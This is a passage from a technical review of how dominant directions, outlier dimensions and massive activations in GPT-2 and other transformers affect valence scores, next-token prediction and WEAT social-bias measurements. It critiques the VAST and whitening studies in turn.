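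Removing the top components raised the valence scores in every context, whereas the simple form of the hypothesis that these components carry word meaning predicted a fall. The top layer already contained valence, but in directions that had barely affected cosine similarity.

Scores in the top layer dropped even in the bleached context, which has almost no surrounding meaning, and in the aligned context, where the sentence's valence matches the word's. If the top layer scored badly because its large neurons held the meaning of the surrounding sentence and obscured the word's, scores in these two contexts should have stayed high. Wolfe and Caliskan took the drop as a sign that the large neurons hold something other than the valence of the context.

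The scores after removal support the same conclusion. Deleting the eight components raised all four scores by nearly the same amount. The gap between the best and worst context was .28 before removal and .31 after, so the sentence influenced the result about as much as before. If the components had held most of the sentence's valence, deleting them should have brought the scores closer together. However, the misaligned score after removal is clearly positive, at .54, so the word's own valence outweighs that of a sentence designed to contradict it.

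The aligned scores should be discounted because the sentence around each word states its approximate human rating, and the pleasant attribute words also appear in pleasant sentences. A hidden state that encoded only the surrounding sentence would still get a high score. The bleached context is the fairest test of what GPT-2 represents about the word itself, and its score of .76 is well below the .88 that Toney-Wails and Caliskan had obtained with static vectors.

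### Layer 8 and the layers around it

This problem is much weaker in most of GPT-2's layers. In layer 11, one below the top, the uncorrected scores were .76 in the bleached context, .77 in the aligned, .72 in the random and .55 in the misaligned. In the top layer, the bleached score falls to .32, and removing eight components brings it back to .76. The random score falls to .17 and recovers only to .58. Either some of the valence disappears in the last layer or the deletion removes some of it, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

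Word-level valence is clearest in layer 8. There the random, bleached and misaligned scores came within .01 of each other on all three lexica, so the hidden state reflected the word's valence and very little of the sentence's. Removing two components from this layer gave scores of .87 in the bleached context and .90 in the aligned one. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that .90 beats the best score for static vectors, .88, but the aligned context itself supplies the word's rating. The bleached score is about equal to the static one.

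Layer 8 also matters for rarer words. On Warriner's much larger lexicon, words that GPT-2 represents with a single token scored .70 at layer 0, before any processing by the model. Words that it splits into pieces reached their best score, .46, only at layer 8. The last piece of a split word gave better scores than the average of its pieces. This makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last piece's representation can include information from the whole word.

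Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the same vectors captured similarity between words, using layer 8 and the bleached context with two components removed. The correlation with human ratings was .50 on SimLex-999 and .66 on WordSim-353, compared with best earlier GPT-2 results of .45 and .64. The gain on WordSim-353 is too small to mean much with only 353 word pairs.

One of the earlier baselines came from Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). Ethayarajh collected a word's hidden states from many sentences, ran PCA on those alone and used the first component as the word's vector. The results were markedly worse for GPT-2 than for BERT. Wolfe and Caliskan discarded the first component, but they computed it across many different words, so it can be an entirely different direction from the one Ethayarajh kept.

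The similarity check does little to support the top-layer result because the main figures come from layer 8, not the last layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel's deletions had not helped.

Wolfe and Caliskan report that valence scores also improved after removal in six architectures besides GPT-2, and in seven languages in the multilingual model MT5. Their highest scores, .89 in the bleached context and .93 in the aligned context, came from layer 12 of 32 in GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters.

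### Reading valence without deleting anything

If valence is present but hidden from cosine similarity, other ways of reducing the influence of the large coordinates should reveal it too. Whitening shrinks the dominant directions without removing them. Ono and colleagues ran the two non-social WEAT tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, on GPT-2. The expected association with pleasantness emerged in both only after whitening. Valence can therefore show up while the dominant directions are still present, as long as they no longer outweigh everything else.

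A trained classifier can also reduce the effect of a large coordinate by learning to give it a small weight. Sajjad and colleagues fed hidden states to a small neural network that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. Of their six tasks, this was the only one on which no correction made a significant difference, and accuracy with and without correction stayed within about one percentage point. Sentence sentiment is close to single-word valence, though not the same, and the classifier apparently didn't need corrected vectors to predict it.

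Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, measured valence from GPT-2's next-word scores instead of comparing hidden states. They gave the model a prompt stating that two words are associated, with the first word filled in and the second left blank. They converted the model's scores for the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words as the next word into probabilities that add up to 1, then compared the pleasant words with the unpleasant ones. On Bellezza's lexicon, the results correlated with human ratings at .79 for one wording of the prompt and .85 for another, with no components removed.

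Those scores are computed by applying the unembedding matrix to the top-layer hidden state, so the model's own weights can extract valence from an uncorrected state even though cosine similarity can't. However, that hidden state is taken at the end of the prompt, not at the word itself. Hodel and colleagues also chose their prompt wording by testing variations on GPT-2 against human ratings, including valence ratings, which probably inflates the scores. They present .79 and .85 as improvements on VAST's .76, but .76 is the corrected score for the top layer, and layer 8 had already reached .87.

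### What the recovery leaves open

Wolfe and Caliskan describe the eight components they removed as non-semantic. The recovery shows that valence survives outside those components, but they could also contain some valence, so it doesn't establish that they are non-semantic.

In a variation on the two-coordinate example, suppose the large coordinate is +10 for six in ten pleasant words and −10 for the other four, with the signs reversed for unpleasant words. The small coordinate is still +1 for every pleasant word and −1 for every unpleasant one. If the attribute words follow the same pattern, the SC-WEAT scores correlate with pleasantness at only about .25, because the large coordinate almost entirely determines them. Removing the first principal component raises the correlation to 1. The removed component itself correlates with pleasantness at .20, so the increase doesn't show that the component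 was unrelated to pleasantness.

GPT-2's uncorrected top-layer score in the bleached context raises the same question. It was .32, which is low but well above zero, so either the small coordinates still contributed a little or the dominant ones carry some valence themselves.

The low score before removal limits how much valence the dominant directions can hold, at least as cosine similarity weighs them. If the largest direction tracked pleasantness closely, that score would have been high. But the eight directions differ in size. The seventh or eighth could track valence quite closely and barely affect cosine similarity because it is so much smaller than the first, and the experiment would have removed that valence information too.

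The direct check is to score only the eight removed components. Researchers could project each word onto those eight directions, then either rerun the SC-WEAT or fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from the eight projections. The regression is more sensitive because it can pick out a small component, but it needs a baseline, since eight random numbers per word would reach a multiple correlation of about .14 with 399 ratings by chance.

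Removing eight random directions would test whether the recovery depends on deleting the top components in particular. Random removal would probably change very little, since eight random directions out of 768 hold about 1% of the variance on average. Subtracting only the mean would also help separate the effects of the first and third steps of the procedure.

The main text of the VAST paper reports neither a score for the removed components nor a random removal, and none of its references to the appendix mentions either. The abstract of Wolfe's thesis on VAST lists two validations, better results on other word tasks and correlations with ratings of dominance and arousal, but neither tests the removed components for valence. The omission is a little frustrating because Wolfe and Caliskan did extract the top components and test them alone on grammar, and they could have tested the same vectors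 against the valence ratings.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) later used a control of this type. A direction extracted from stories about emotions correlated with a sentiment lexicon at .74 to .78, while random directions of the same length correlated at about .10. With .10 as a rough baseline, a removed component that correlated with valence at that level would be unremarkable, but one at .40 would be hard to call non-semantic.

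There is also good evidence that a top component can carry valence when each vector represents an emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes PCA on such vectors, taken from two recent open models as they processed stories. The first component correlated with human valence ratings. In one of the models, Apertus 8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the layers and exceeded .60 about two thirds of the way up. This doesn't conflict with VAST, because PCA finds whatever varies most in a set of vectors, and vectors for different emotions differ mostly in how pleasant the emotions are.

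The choice of vectors could therefore affect the VAST result. Mu and Viswanath fitted PCA to the whole vocabulary, so that the top directions would reflect what all words share. Wolfe and Caliskan don't specify in the main text which words they used. Bellezza's lexicon consists mostly of very pleasant and very unpleasant words, so valence accounts for more of the variation there than in ordinary vocabulary. If they fitted PCA to those 399 words, it is more likely that removing the eight components also removed some valence, which makes the rise from .32 to .76 more impressive.

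## What do the dominant directions encode instead?

Removing eight components from GPT-2's top layer makes word valence readable but doesn't show what those components encode. GPT-2 computes its next-token scores directly from that layer, so they may encode more about the next word than the current one. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this with two grammar tasks, and later work on larger models led to a more specific answer.

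### Grammar in GPT-2's top components

One task used the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of English sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. Wolfe and Caliskan took the top-layer hidden state of each sentence's last word and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label from the whole vector, the top components alone, or the vector after nullification. They scored the predictions by weighted F1, which balances false alarms against misses and runs from 0 to 1. The top 11 components alone scored .65, the same as the whole 768-coordinate vector and better than any nullified version.

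The other task was to predict whether the last word of a sentence was a noun, using either that word's vector or the previous word's. The previous word's top eight components scored .62, and the rest of its vector scored .59. Its top components also always did better than the last word's own top components. When the task used a full set of part-of-speech labels, the previous word's top components scored nearly as well as the rest of its vector, which fell to .52 when 12 components were removed.

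The margins are small. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepted every sentence would score about .58. On a test set of a thousand sentences, about the size of CoLA's, chance can move a score by three points in either direction, which is as much as the gap between .62 and .59. The regression may also favour the top components, because standard software penalizes large weights, and small coordinates need large weights to have any effect.

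It is more impressive that 8 or 11 numbers did as well as several hundred, though the paper's main text does not report how well 8 random directions would have done. The comparison between neighbouring words is also fairer than the others because it uses the same number of components for both words, and its result favours the word whose vector GPT-2 uses to predict the next one. These results are reasonable evidence that the top components hold information about the coming word, but weak evidence that the information is specifically about grammar. Wolfe and Caliskan leave open exactly what the components encode.

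### A standing push towards common words

Macocco and colleagues give the fullest current account. They studied outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values for at least half of all inputs, in the last layers of eight newer models. They gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded which token it predicted next. They then repeated the test twice, once with the outlier dimensions set to zero and once with every other coordinate set to zero.

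| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Different tokens predicted: full / without / only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 / 11,116 / 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 / 7,098 / 712 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 / 12,030 / 150 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 / 13,320 / 655 |
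| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 / 11,233 / 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 / 9,026 / 85 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 / 8,539 / 79 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 / 1,821 / 96 |

Pythia-12B lost almost nine points of accuracy when its 36 outlier dimensions, out of 5,120, were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B also predicted a wider range of tokens, and fewer of them were common words.

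When only the outlier dimensions remained, Pythia-12B predicted *the* for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and *a* for another 5,015. Llama-8B most often predicted *in*. Predicting such common words is occasionally right, because *the* and *a* alone account for 7.5% of the correct answers.

The mechanism runs through the unembedding matrix. A token's score, or logit, is the sum of the hidden state's coordinates multiplied by the token's row in that matrix, so Macocco and colleagues could split it into a part from the set *O* of outlier dimensions and a part from everything else:

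$$\text{logit}(t)=\sum_{i\in O}U_{t,i}\,h_i+\sum_{i\notin O}U_{t,i}\,h_i$$

In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions of the last-layer hidden state add about 5 to the logit of a favoured token such as *the*. The model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, so an extra 5 multiplies that token's odds against an unfavoured token by nearly 150.

Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions still favoured *the* just as strongly in passages where Pythia-12B predicted *States*, whether or not that prediction was correct. The other 5,084 coordinates together raised the logit of *States* enough to make it the top prediction. The outlier dimensions therefore act much like a constant added to the logits of common tokens, and the rest of the hidden state adjusts the prediction to the context.

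Fixed weights seem to produce these values. In Pythia-12B, many of the largest weights in the last feed-forward network's output matrix correspond to outlier dimensions. So do many of the largest weights and biases in the final layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state just before the prediction. The software library that Wolfe and Caliskan used returns GPT-2's top-layer vectors after this normalization, which may partly explain why GPT-2's valence score drops so abruptly between layer 11 and the top layer.

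The role of outlier dimensions in predicting common words develops during training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension, yet the model already predicted *the*, *that* and *and* too often. It had several dozen by step 4,000, but removing them became more harmful later, cutting accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3% by step 16,000. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to favour common words by other means and then came to rely on a few specialized dimensions to do so.

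The frequent-token account fits five of the eight models, so the pattern is common but not universal. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits roughly cancel out, and removing these dimensions has little effect. Removing them from Stable-12B greatly lowers its accuracy, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens rather than more.

GPT-2 was not among the eight, so applying the account to VAST is an inference, but it fits well. When GPT-2 processes "This is murder", it uses the top-layer state at *murder* to predict what comes next. A strong push towards common continuations would make that state resemble the state at *peace*, and any variation in the push would reflect which continuations are likely, not necessarily how pleasant the word is. The account could also explain part of the noun result. Nouns are rarer on average than pronouns and other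 function words, so a component that tracks whether a common word is likely next would help predict whether the next word is a noun.

### The opposite result in BERT

Earlier work on BERT seems to contradict this account. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identified two outlier dimensions in BERT-base that had unusually large normalization weights in many layers. Setting those weights and the matching biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but it raised BERT's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions barely changed the loss.

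Removing both dimensions after fine-tuning (further training on a specific labelled task) did just as much damage, cutting BERT's score on a test of sentence similarity by 44.1 points from 88.8. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, the score fell by only 1.6 points. This is probably because the later layers had come to depend on the large values and fine-tuning adjusted them to do without. BERT could not have recovered so easily if the two dimensions had held irreplaceable knowledge about language.

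A larger version of GPT-2 was less affected. Disabling its most disruptive dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six dimensions at once raised its perplexity more than 300-fold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options over which a model spreads its prediction, so lower is better.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT fill them in. With the outlier dimensions disabled, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often, the reverse of what happened in Pythia-12B.

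Macocco and colleagues attribute the conflict to different kinds of models and different definitions of an outlier. Where the dimensions are removed probably matters too. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last-layer state, after the model had processed the context, whereas Puccetti and colleagues disabled the dimensions in every layer, so each layer passed damaged input to the next. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling them only in BERT's last layer did not disrupt the model.

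A model that cannot use context well relies mostly on how common each word is, as Pythia-12B's predictions early in training illustrate. BERT's shift towards common words may therefore result from general damage to the model. None of these studies removed last-layer outlier dimensions from both kinds of model using the same definition of an outlier, which would test this directly.

The studies also relate the dimensions to word frequency. Macocco and colleagues looked at the frequency of the token the model is about to predict. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of BERT's outlier dimensions tracks how often the token being encoded appears in training text. For one dimension, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing it also did the most harm. For the other, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal did more harm near the top. So BERT's outlier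 dimensions do hold information about how common the current word is, which could also affect bias tests that compare common names with rare ones.

To test whether word frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point on differently prepared text. In the model trained on ordinary sentences, removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy on a language-inference task from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had about a tenth as many separator tokens, and removing its worst outlier lowered accuracy more, from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they flattened the word distribution by replacing half the occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Removing that model's worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8% to 74.4%.

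This is evidence that skewed word frequencies help cause the outlier effect. But scrambling half the common words also ruins a lot of grammar, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker partly because the model is weaker.

### A sentiment label in one coordinate

One result looks like direct evidence that the dominant directions carry meaning. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks and kept only the highest-variance coordinate in each fine-tuned model. They then classified each input by whether that coordinate's value was above or below a threshold chosen using the training data.

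In GPT-2, using one coordinate worked almost as well as using the full model. On SST-2, a task of telling positive film-review sentences from negative ones, one coordinate scored 91.69% and the full model 91.77%. Across the five tasks, one coordinate averaged 79.66% and the full model 81.90%. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, one coordinate scored the same as the full model on a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question.

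The same method failed in other models. On SST-2, RoBERTa dropped from 94.35% to 63.85%, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell to 54.39%, close to guessing. Sometimes a different outlier worked instead. On the question-answering task, BERT's largest outlier did poorly, but its fifth largest came within 0.56% of the full model.

GPT-2's result on SST-2 seriously challenges any claim that outlier dimensions cannot hold meaning, because positive and negative reviews differ in something very close to valence. It also contradicts Timkey and van Schijndel's view that these dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions. Removing the top components from this fine-tuned GPT-2 before measuring sentiment could delete the sentiment signal.

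The same coordinate may not carry word valence in the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning on SST-2 changes the weights so that the final hidden state separates positive from negative reviews. A small change in the weights can greatly shift a coordinate that already varies widely, so fine-tuning can easily use it to encode that distinction. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but what those dimensions encode could still have changed.

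The other tasks support this reading. After Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task, high-variance coordinates also separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases and answers from non-answers. We wouldn't expect a coordinate with a fixed meaning such as pleasantness to show whether a sentence answers a question. It seems more likely that these coordinates are general-purpose, and that fine-tuning can make them encode whatever label the task requires.

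Rudman and colleagues used vectors for whole sentences and chose the threshold from labelled examples, whereas VAST uses vectors for individual words, from a model not trained on valence labels, and compares them by cosine similarity. A closer test of the carrying view would apply the threshold method to GPT-2 before fine-tuning, using Bellezza's words instead of film reviews.

### How massive activations arise

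Outlier dimensions in the last layer directly affect the scores for the next token. Massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens and mostly in the middle layers, affect the output indirectly, through attention.

When a transformer processes a token, it divides its attention among the available tokens using weights that must add up to 1, even if none of those tokens is relevant. In that case, the weight usually concentrates on a token with little content, most often the first one in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the attention heads of Llama and other widely used models.

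Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the extreme values at these tokens arise and disappear. In GPT-style models, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its hidden state towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies hidden states that point in that direction. Each later block adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the huge values persist until a block near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In the 64-block Llama 2 7B, they appear at block 4 and vanish at block 62.

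Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% of the items developed massive activations. Before the next attention step, the model normalizes the hidden state by dividing every coordinate by the same number, which shrinks the few enormous values to a moderate size and the ordinary ones to near zero. Because the enormous values also keep nearly the same proportions from token to token, different first tokens end up with nearly identical vectors, with cosines close to 1.

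A massive activation can therefore mask a word's valence in cosine similarity even more than an outlier dimension can. This effect is consistent with GPT-2's lower valence score in layer 7 when the word comes first instead of after a start marker, but it does not explain the low top-layer scores in the VAST experiment, where the word came at the end of a sentence.

Sun and colleagues' explanation uses a formula in which one step inside the feed-forward block leaves its input almost unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found this to be approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the trigger for massive activations to a single input coordinate. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one sequence while all the others stayed below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random numbers and moved the largest one into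 position 894, massive activations appeared in the output, so the trigger does not depend on meaningful text. Moving the same number to either of two other positions did not produce them.

Chance determines which coordinates become largest. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, and found no overlap between versions in the three largest coordinates at the sink token. In one version, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. These results alone are weak evidence about what the coordinates encode, since training could store any feature at any position. There is stronger evidence from a smaller model, where the same three coordinates remained the largest across ten unrelated passages of text.

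McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard training technique that continually shrinks a model's weights, limits how large the values get. Sun and colleagues saw the same in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the largest activation reached 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it. The larger activations did not improve perplexity, which was slightly worse without weight decay (10.4 against 10.1).

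### Artifact or function?

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations. Sun and colleagues regard them as an artifact of the usual design, in which the model normalizes each block's input but doesn't limit what the block adds to the hidden state. They trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with other designs. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

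| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normalization | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Usual normalization plus a learned gate on attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The two alternative normalization designs nearly eliminated massive activations without making predictions worse, but the attention sinks remained. The learned gate, which can reduce an attention head's output depending on the context, removed most of the sinks as well. Sinks seem to be a makeshift way to turn off attention when it isn't useful, so a model with a gate that does this directly has little need for them.

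Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations are functional. Vemula built a transformer with separate channels for working space and the final answer, and the model made its predictions only from the answer channel. That channel still developed an outlier, which counts against one version of the artifact view, that massive activations arise because a single hidden state has to serve both purposes. In a 290-million-parameter model, the channel's largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard design, but the outlier was more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the channel made the outlier more concentrated still.

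This is good evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence that massive activations are necessary. Vemula also trained a standard model with an extra normalization step inside attention, which reduced the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token. That model predicted text about as well as the others. The 290-million-parameter models also predicted text worse than the 160-million-parameter ones, with a perplexity of about 56 against 41, so they may not have had enough training for their results to be conclusive.

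Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, take an intermediate position, concluding that attention sinks are useful but too strong by default. They masked some of the coordinates that normalization amplifies most before attention. This weakened the massive activations' influence without removing it. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores rose slightly on all five tests of knowledge and reasoning, for example from 53.77 to 54.32 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The gains are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest that a trained model can tolerate weaker sinks.

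Sun and colleagues provide the most informative results because they trained much larger models and changed the design directly. A standard transformer uses its massive activations, so deleting them after training can badly damage it, but a transformer with a different design can learn to predict text equally well without them.

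## What happens to measured social bias?

Wolfe and Caliskan also ran the ten standard WEAT tests on GPT-2's top layer, before and after they removed the mean and eight components. They used the bleached context, with sentences such as "This is Tyrone" and "This is algebra". After the removal, eight of the ten effect sizes moved in the stereotype-congruent direction. They should have shrunk if the dominant directions carried social bias.

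### Eight of ten tests

Wolfe and Caliskan present the results as a bar chart. Their main text gives no effect sizes or *p*-values and does not identify the two exceptions.

In a later comparison, Hodel and colleagues, a team that includes Caliskan, credit VAST with an F1 score of .82 for detecting the ten associations in GPT-2. If all ten count as real, that score corresponds to detecting seven, so three tests probably still had an effect size of zero or below after the removal. Only two tests failed to move towards the stereotype, so at least one of those three must have moved towards it but stayed at or below zero.

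Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the components that distort word meaning in GPT-2 "also mask differential biases". In their view, the large neurons are useful to the model but interfere with measuring associations by cosine similarity. They add that this helps explain why other researchers had found bias in the text GPT-2 writes. They acknowledge that some effect sizes, especially for names, vary with the number of components removed.

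Rises in eight of the ten tests are suggestive, but not overwhelming, evidence. If each test were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about one time in 18. The tests also overlap, since Race 2 and Race 3 use the same 32 names, and Gender 2 and Gender 3 share their arts words and their male and female terms. The two non-social tests probably rose, because valence became much easier to read. In that case, six of the eight social tests rose.

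### Rescaling instead of deleting

Ono and colleagues ran the same ten tests with a different correction, zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening. They first collected a large reference sample of vectors and computed its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together. They then transformed each word vector *x*:

$$z=W(x-\mu),\qquad W=\Sigma^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

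The columns of *U* are the principal components of the sample, and Λ lists the variance along each. The factors of *W*, applied from right to left, give the word's position along each component, divide that position by the standard deviation along the component, and convert the result back to the original coordinates. After this, the sample has a variance of 1 in every direction.

Nullification and whitening both subtract a mean and then multiply a word's position along component *i* by some factor *g*. They differ only in the factor:

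$$g_i=\begin{cases}0 & i\le k\\ 1 & i>k\end{cases}\ \text{(nullification)}\qquad\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}}\ \text{(whitening)}$$

Here λ is the variance along the component, and ε is a small constant, 0.001, that prevents division by nearly zero. Whitening shrinks a direction with a variance of 10,000 to a hundredth of its size and stretches a direction with a variance of 0.01 more than ninefold. It is therefore gentler than deletion on the strongest directions, but it also amplifies the weakest ones, which may contain useful detail or noise.

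Ono and colleagues prefer whitening partly because nobody has to choose how many components to remove. Whitening still requires choosing ε and a reference sample, and they acknowledge that they did not test how much the results depend on either. They picked ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other whitening. Choosing ZCA does not affect WEAT results, since all whitenings of the same sample differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

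For the transformers, the reference sample came from 100,000 sentences in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each test word's vector came from up to 20 Wikipedia sentences containing the word. The top-layer hidden states of the word's pieces were averaged within each sentence, and the results were then averaged over the sentences.

### GPT-2 after whitening

| Test | *d* before | *p* before | *d* after | *p* after |
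|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.25 | .187 | 1.13 | under .0001 |
| Instruments | −0.87 | .999 | 1.05 | under .0001 |
| Race 1 | 1.24 | under .0001 | 0.57 | .011 |
| Race 2 | 0.94 | .002 | −0.33 | .821 |
| Race 3 | 0.91 | .003 | −0.27 | .771 |
| Gender 1 (career/family) | 0.30 | .290 | 0.59 | .126 |
| Gender 2 (mathematics/arts) | −0.58 | .864 | 0.69 | .087 |
| Gender 3 (science/arts) | −0.54 | .853 | 0.81 | .053 |
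| Disease | −0.01 | .504 | 1.55 | .001 |
| Age | 1.25 | .006 | 1.15 | .006 |

Six effect sizes rose and four fell, and the average went from 0.29 to 0.69.

The most striking change is in the instruments test. Before whitening, GPT-2's geometry reversed a nearly universal association, with weapons closer to the pleasant words than instruments were. The permutation test is one-sided, so a *p*-value of .999 means that fewer than one in a thousand reshufflings gave a result as low as the real one.

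The two tests that compare mathematics or science with the arts also changed sign, but none of the four effect sizes is significant. With eight words in each target set, randomly reshuffling the words gives effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so even an effect size of 0.8 could be due to chance. The rise from 0.30 to 0.59 in the career test is too small to interpret.

The disease result has the smallest *p*-value the test can produce, about .001, because there are only 924 ways to divide 12 words into two groups of six. But some of the association could be grammatical. All six mental-illness words are adjectives, such as *gloomy* and *tearful*, while five of the six physical-illness words are nouns, such as *influenza* and *virus*. The "temporary" attributes are also all adjectives, while the "permanent" ones include the adverbs *always* and *forever*. *Chronic* is also an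 ordinary medical term for physical disease, so its closeness to *illness* doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype about mental health.

All four tests that fell pair people's names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The age test barely changed. Race 1 fell by more than half but stayed significant, while Race 2 and Race 3 dropped slightly below zero, which is indistinguishable from no association.

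A large coordinate can create an association as well as hide one. Suppose a pleasant word is at (10, 1), an unpleasant word at (−10, −1) and a name at (10, −1). The name's cosine is 0.98 with the pleasant word and −0.98 with the unpleasant word, entirely because of the first coordinate, even though the name matches the unpleasant word on the second. Ono and colleagues suggest that the word lists in the race tests lie differently along the dominant directions than those in the other tests, but have not identified the cause.

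### Seven models

The other six models were BERT, RoBERTa, the two contrastively trained SimCSE models, and the static vectors GloVe and word2vec. That makes 70 combinations of model and test. Ono and colleagues classed 12 results as "disappearing" (significant only before whitening), 10 as "emerging" (significant only afterwards) and 48 as "stable" (significant both times or neither time).

| Model | Mean cosine before | Significant before | Lost | Gained | Significant after | Effect sizes up / down |
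|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .192 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 / 9 |
| word2vec | .059 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 / 10 |
| BERT | .821 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 / 6 |
| RoBERTa | .954 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 / 3 |
| GPT-2 | .997 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 / 4 |
| SimCSE-BERT | .386 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 / 2 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | .475 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 / 3 |

The number of significant results fell only slightly, from 44 to 42, but they were not all the same results. Whitening lowered 19 of the 20 effect sizes in the static vectors. In the transformers, it raised 31 of 50, lowered 18 and left one unchanged.

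Results labelled "stable" may still have changed a lot. GPT-2's Race 1 result counts as stable although it fell by more than half. Its science result also counts as stable, although it went from −0.54 to 0.81, because it just missed significance. SimCSE-BERT's disease result counts as emerging because its *p*-value went from .052 to .002, though its effect size changed much less. Ono and colleagues say that 29 of the 70 results either changed significance or shifted by more than 0.5. This count leaves out six results that shifted that far but were non-significant both times. Including them brings the total to 35, or half of the results.

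Race tests account for 8 of the 12 results that disappeared. BERT lost all three of its race results, and GPT-2 lost two. But all six race effects rose in RoBERTa and SimCSE-RoBERTa, so whitening doesn't lower racial bias scores in general. Among the static vectors, GloVe has the same effect sizes for Race 2 and Race 3 (1.32 before whitening and 0.81 after), even though the two tests use different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Word2vec's effect sizes also match across the two tests. Perhaps the same attribute list was used in both by mistake, in which case these four results should count as two.

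### Is the whitened score the right one?

Ono and colleagues describe a fall in measured bias after whitening as correcting an overestimate, and a rise as correcting an underestimate. This assumes that the whitened vectors are more accurate. There is good evidence for this in GPT-2, at least for ordinary words. Whitening greatly improved its agreement with human word-similarity ratings, including those in SimLex-999, and raised its score on a sentence-similarity test from .428 to .596. The non-social WEAT tests also gave the expected results.

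The case is weaker elsewhere. On word similarity, whitening slightly improved word2vec on one set of pairs, slightly worsened it on the other, and made no significant difference to the SimCSE models. It lowered the sentence-similarity scores of BERT, word2vec and both SimCSE models. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, the instruments effect fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Nearly everyone finds instruments more pleasant than weapons, so this drop looks like damage to the vectors rather than the removal of an exaggeration. The disease effect in the same model went from 1.12 to −0.78, and there is little reason to trust the second figure over the first.

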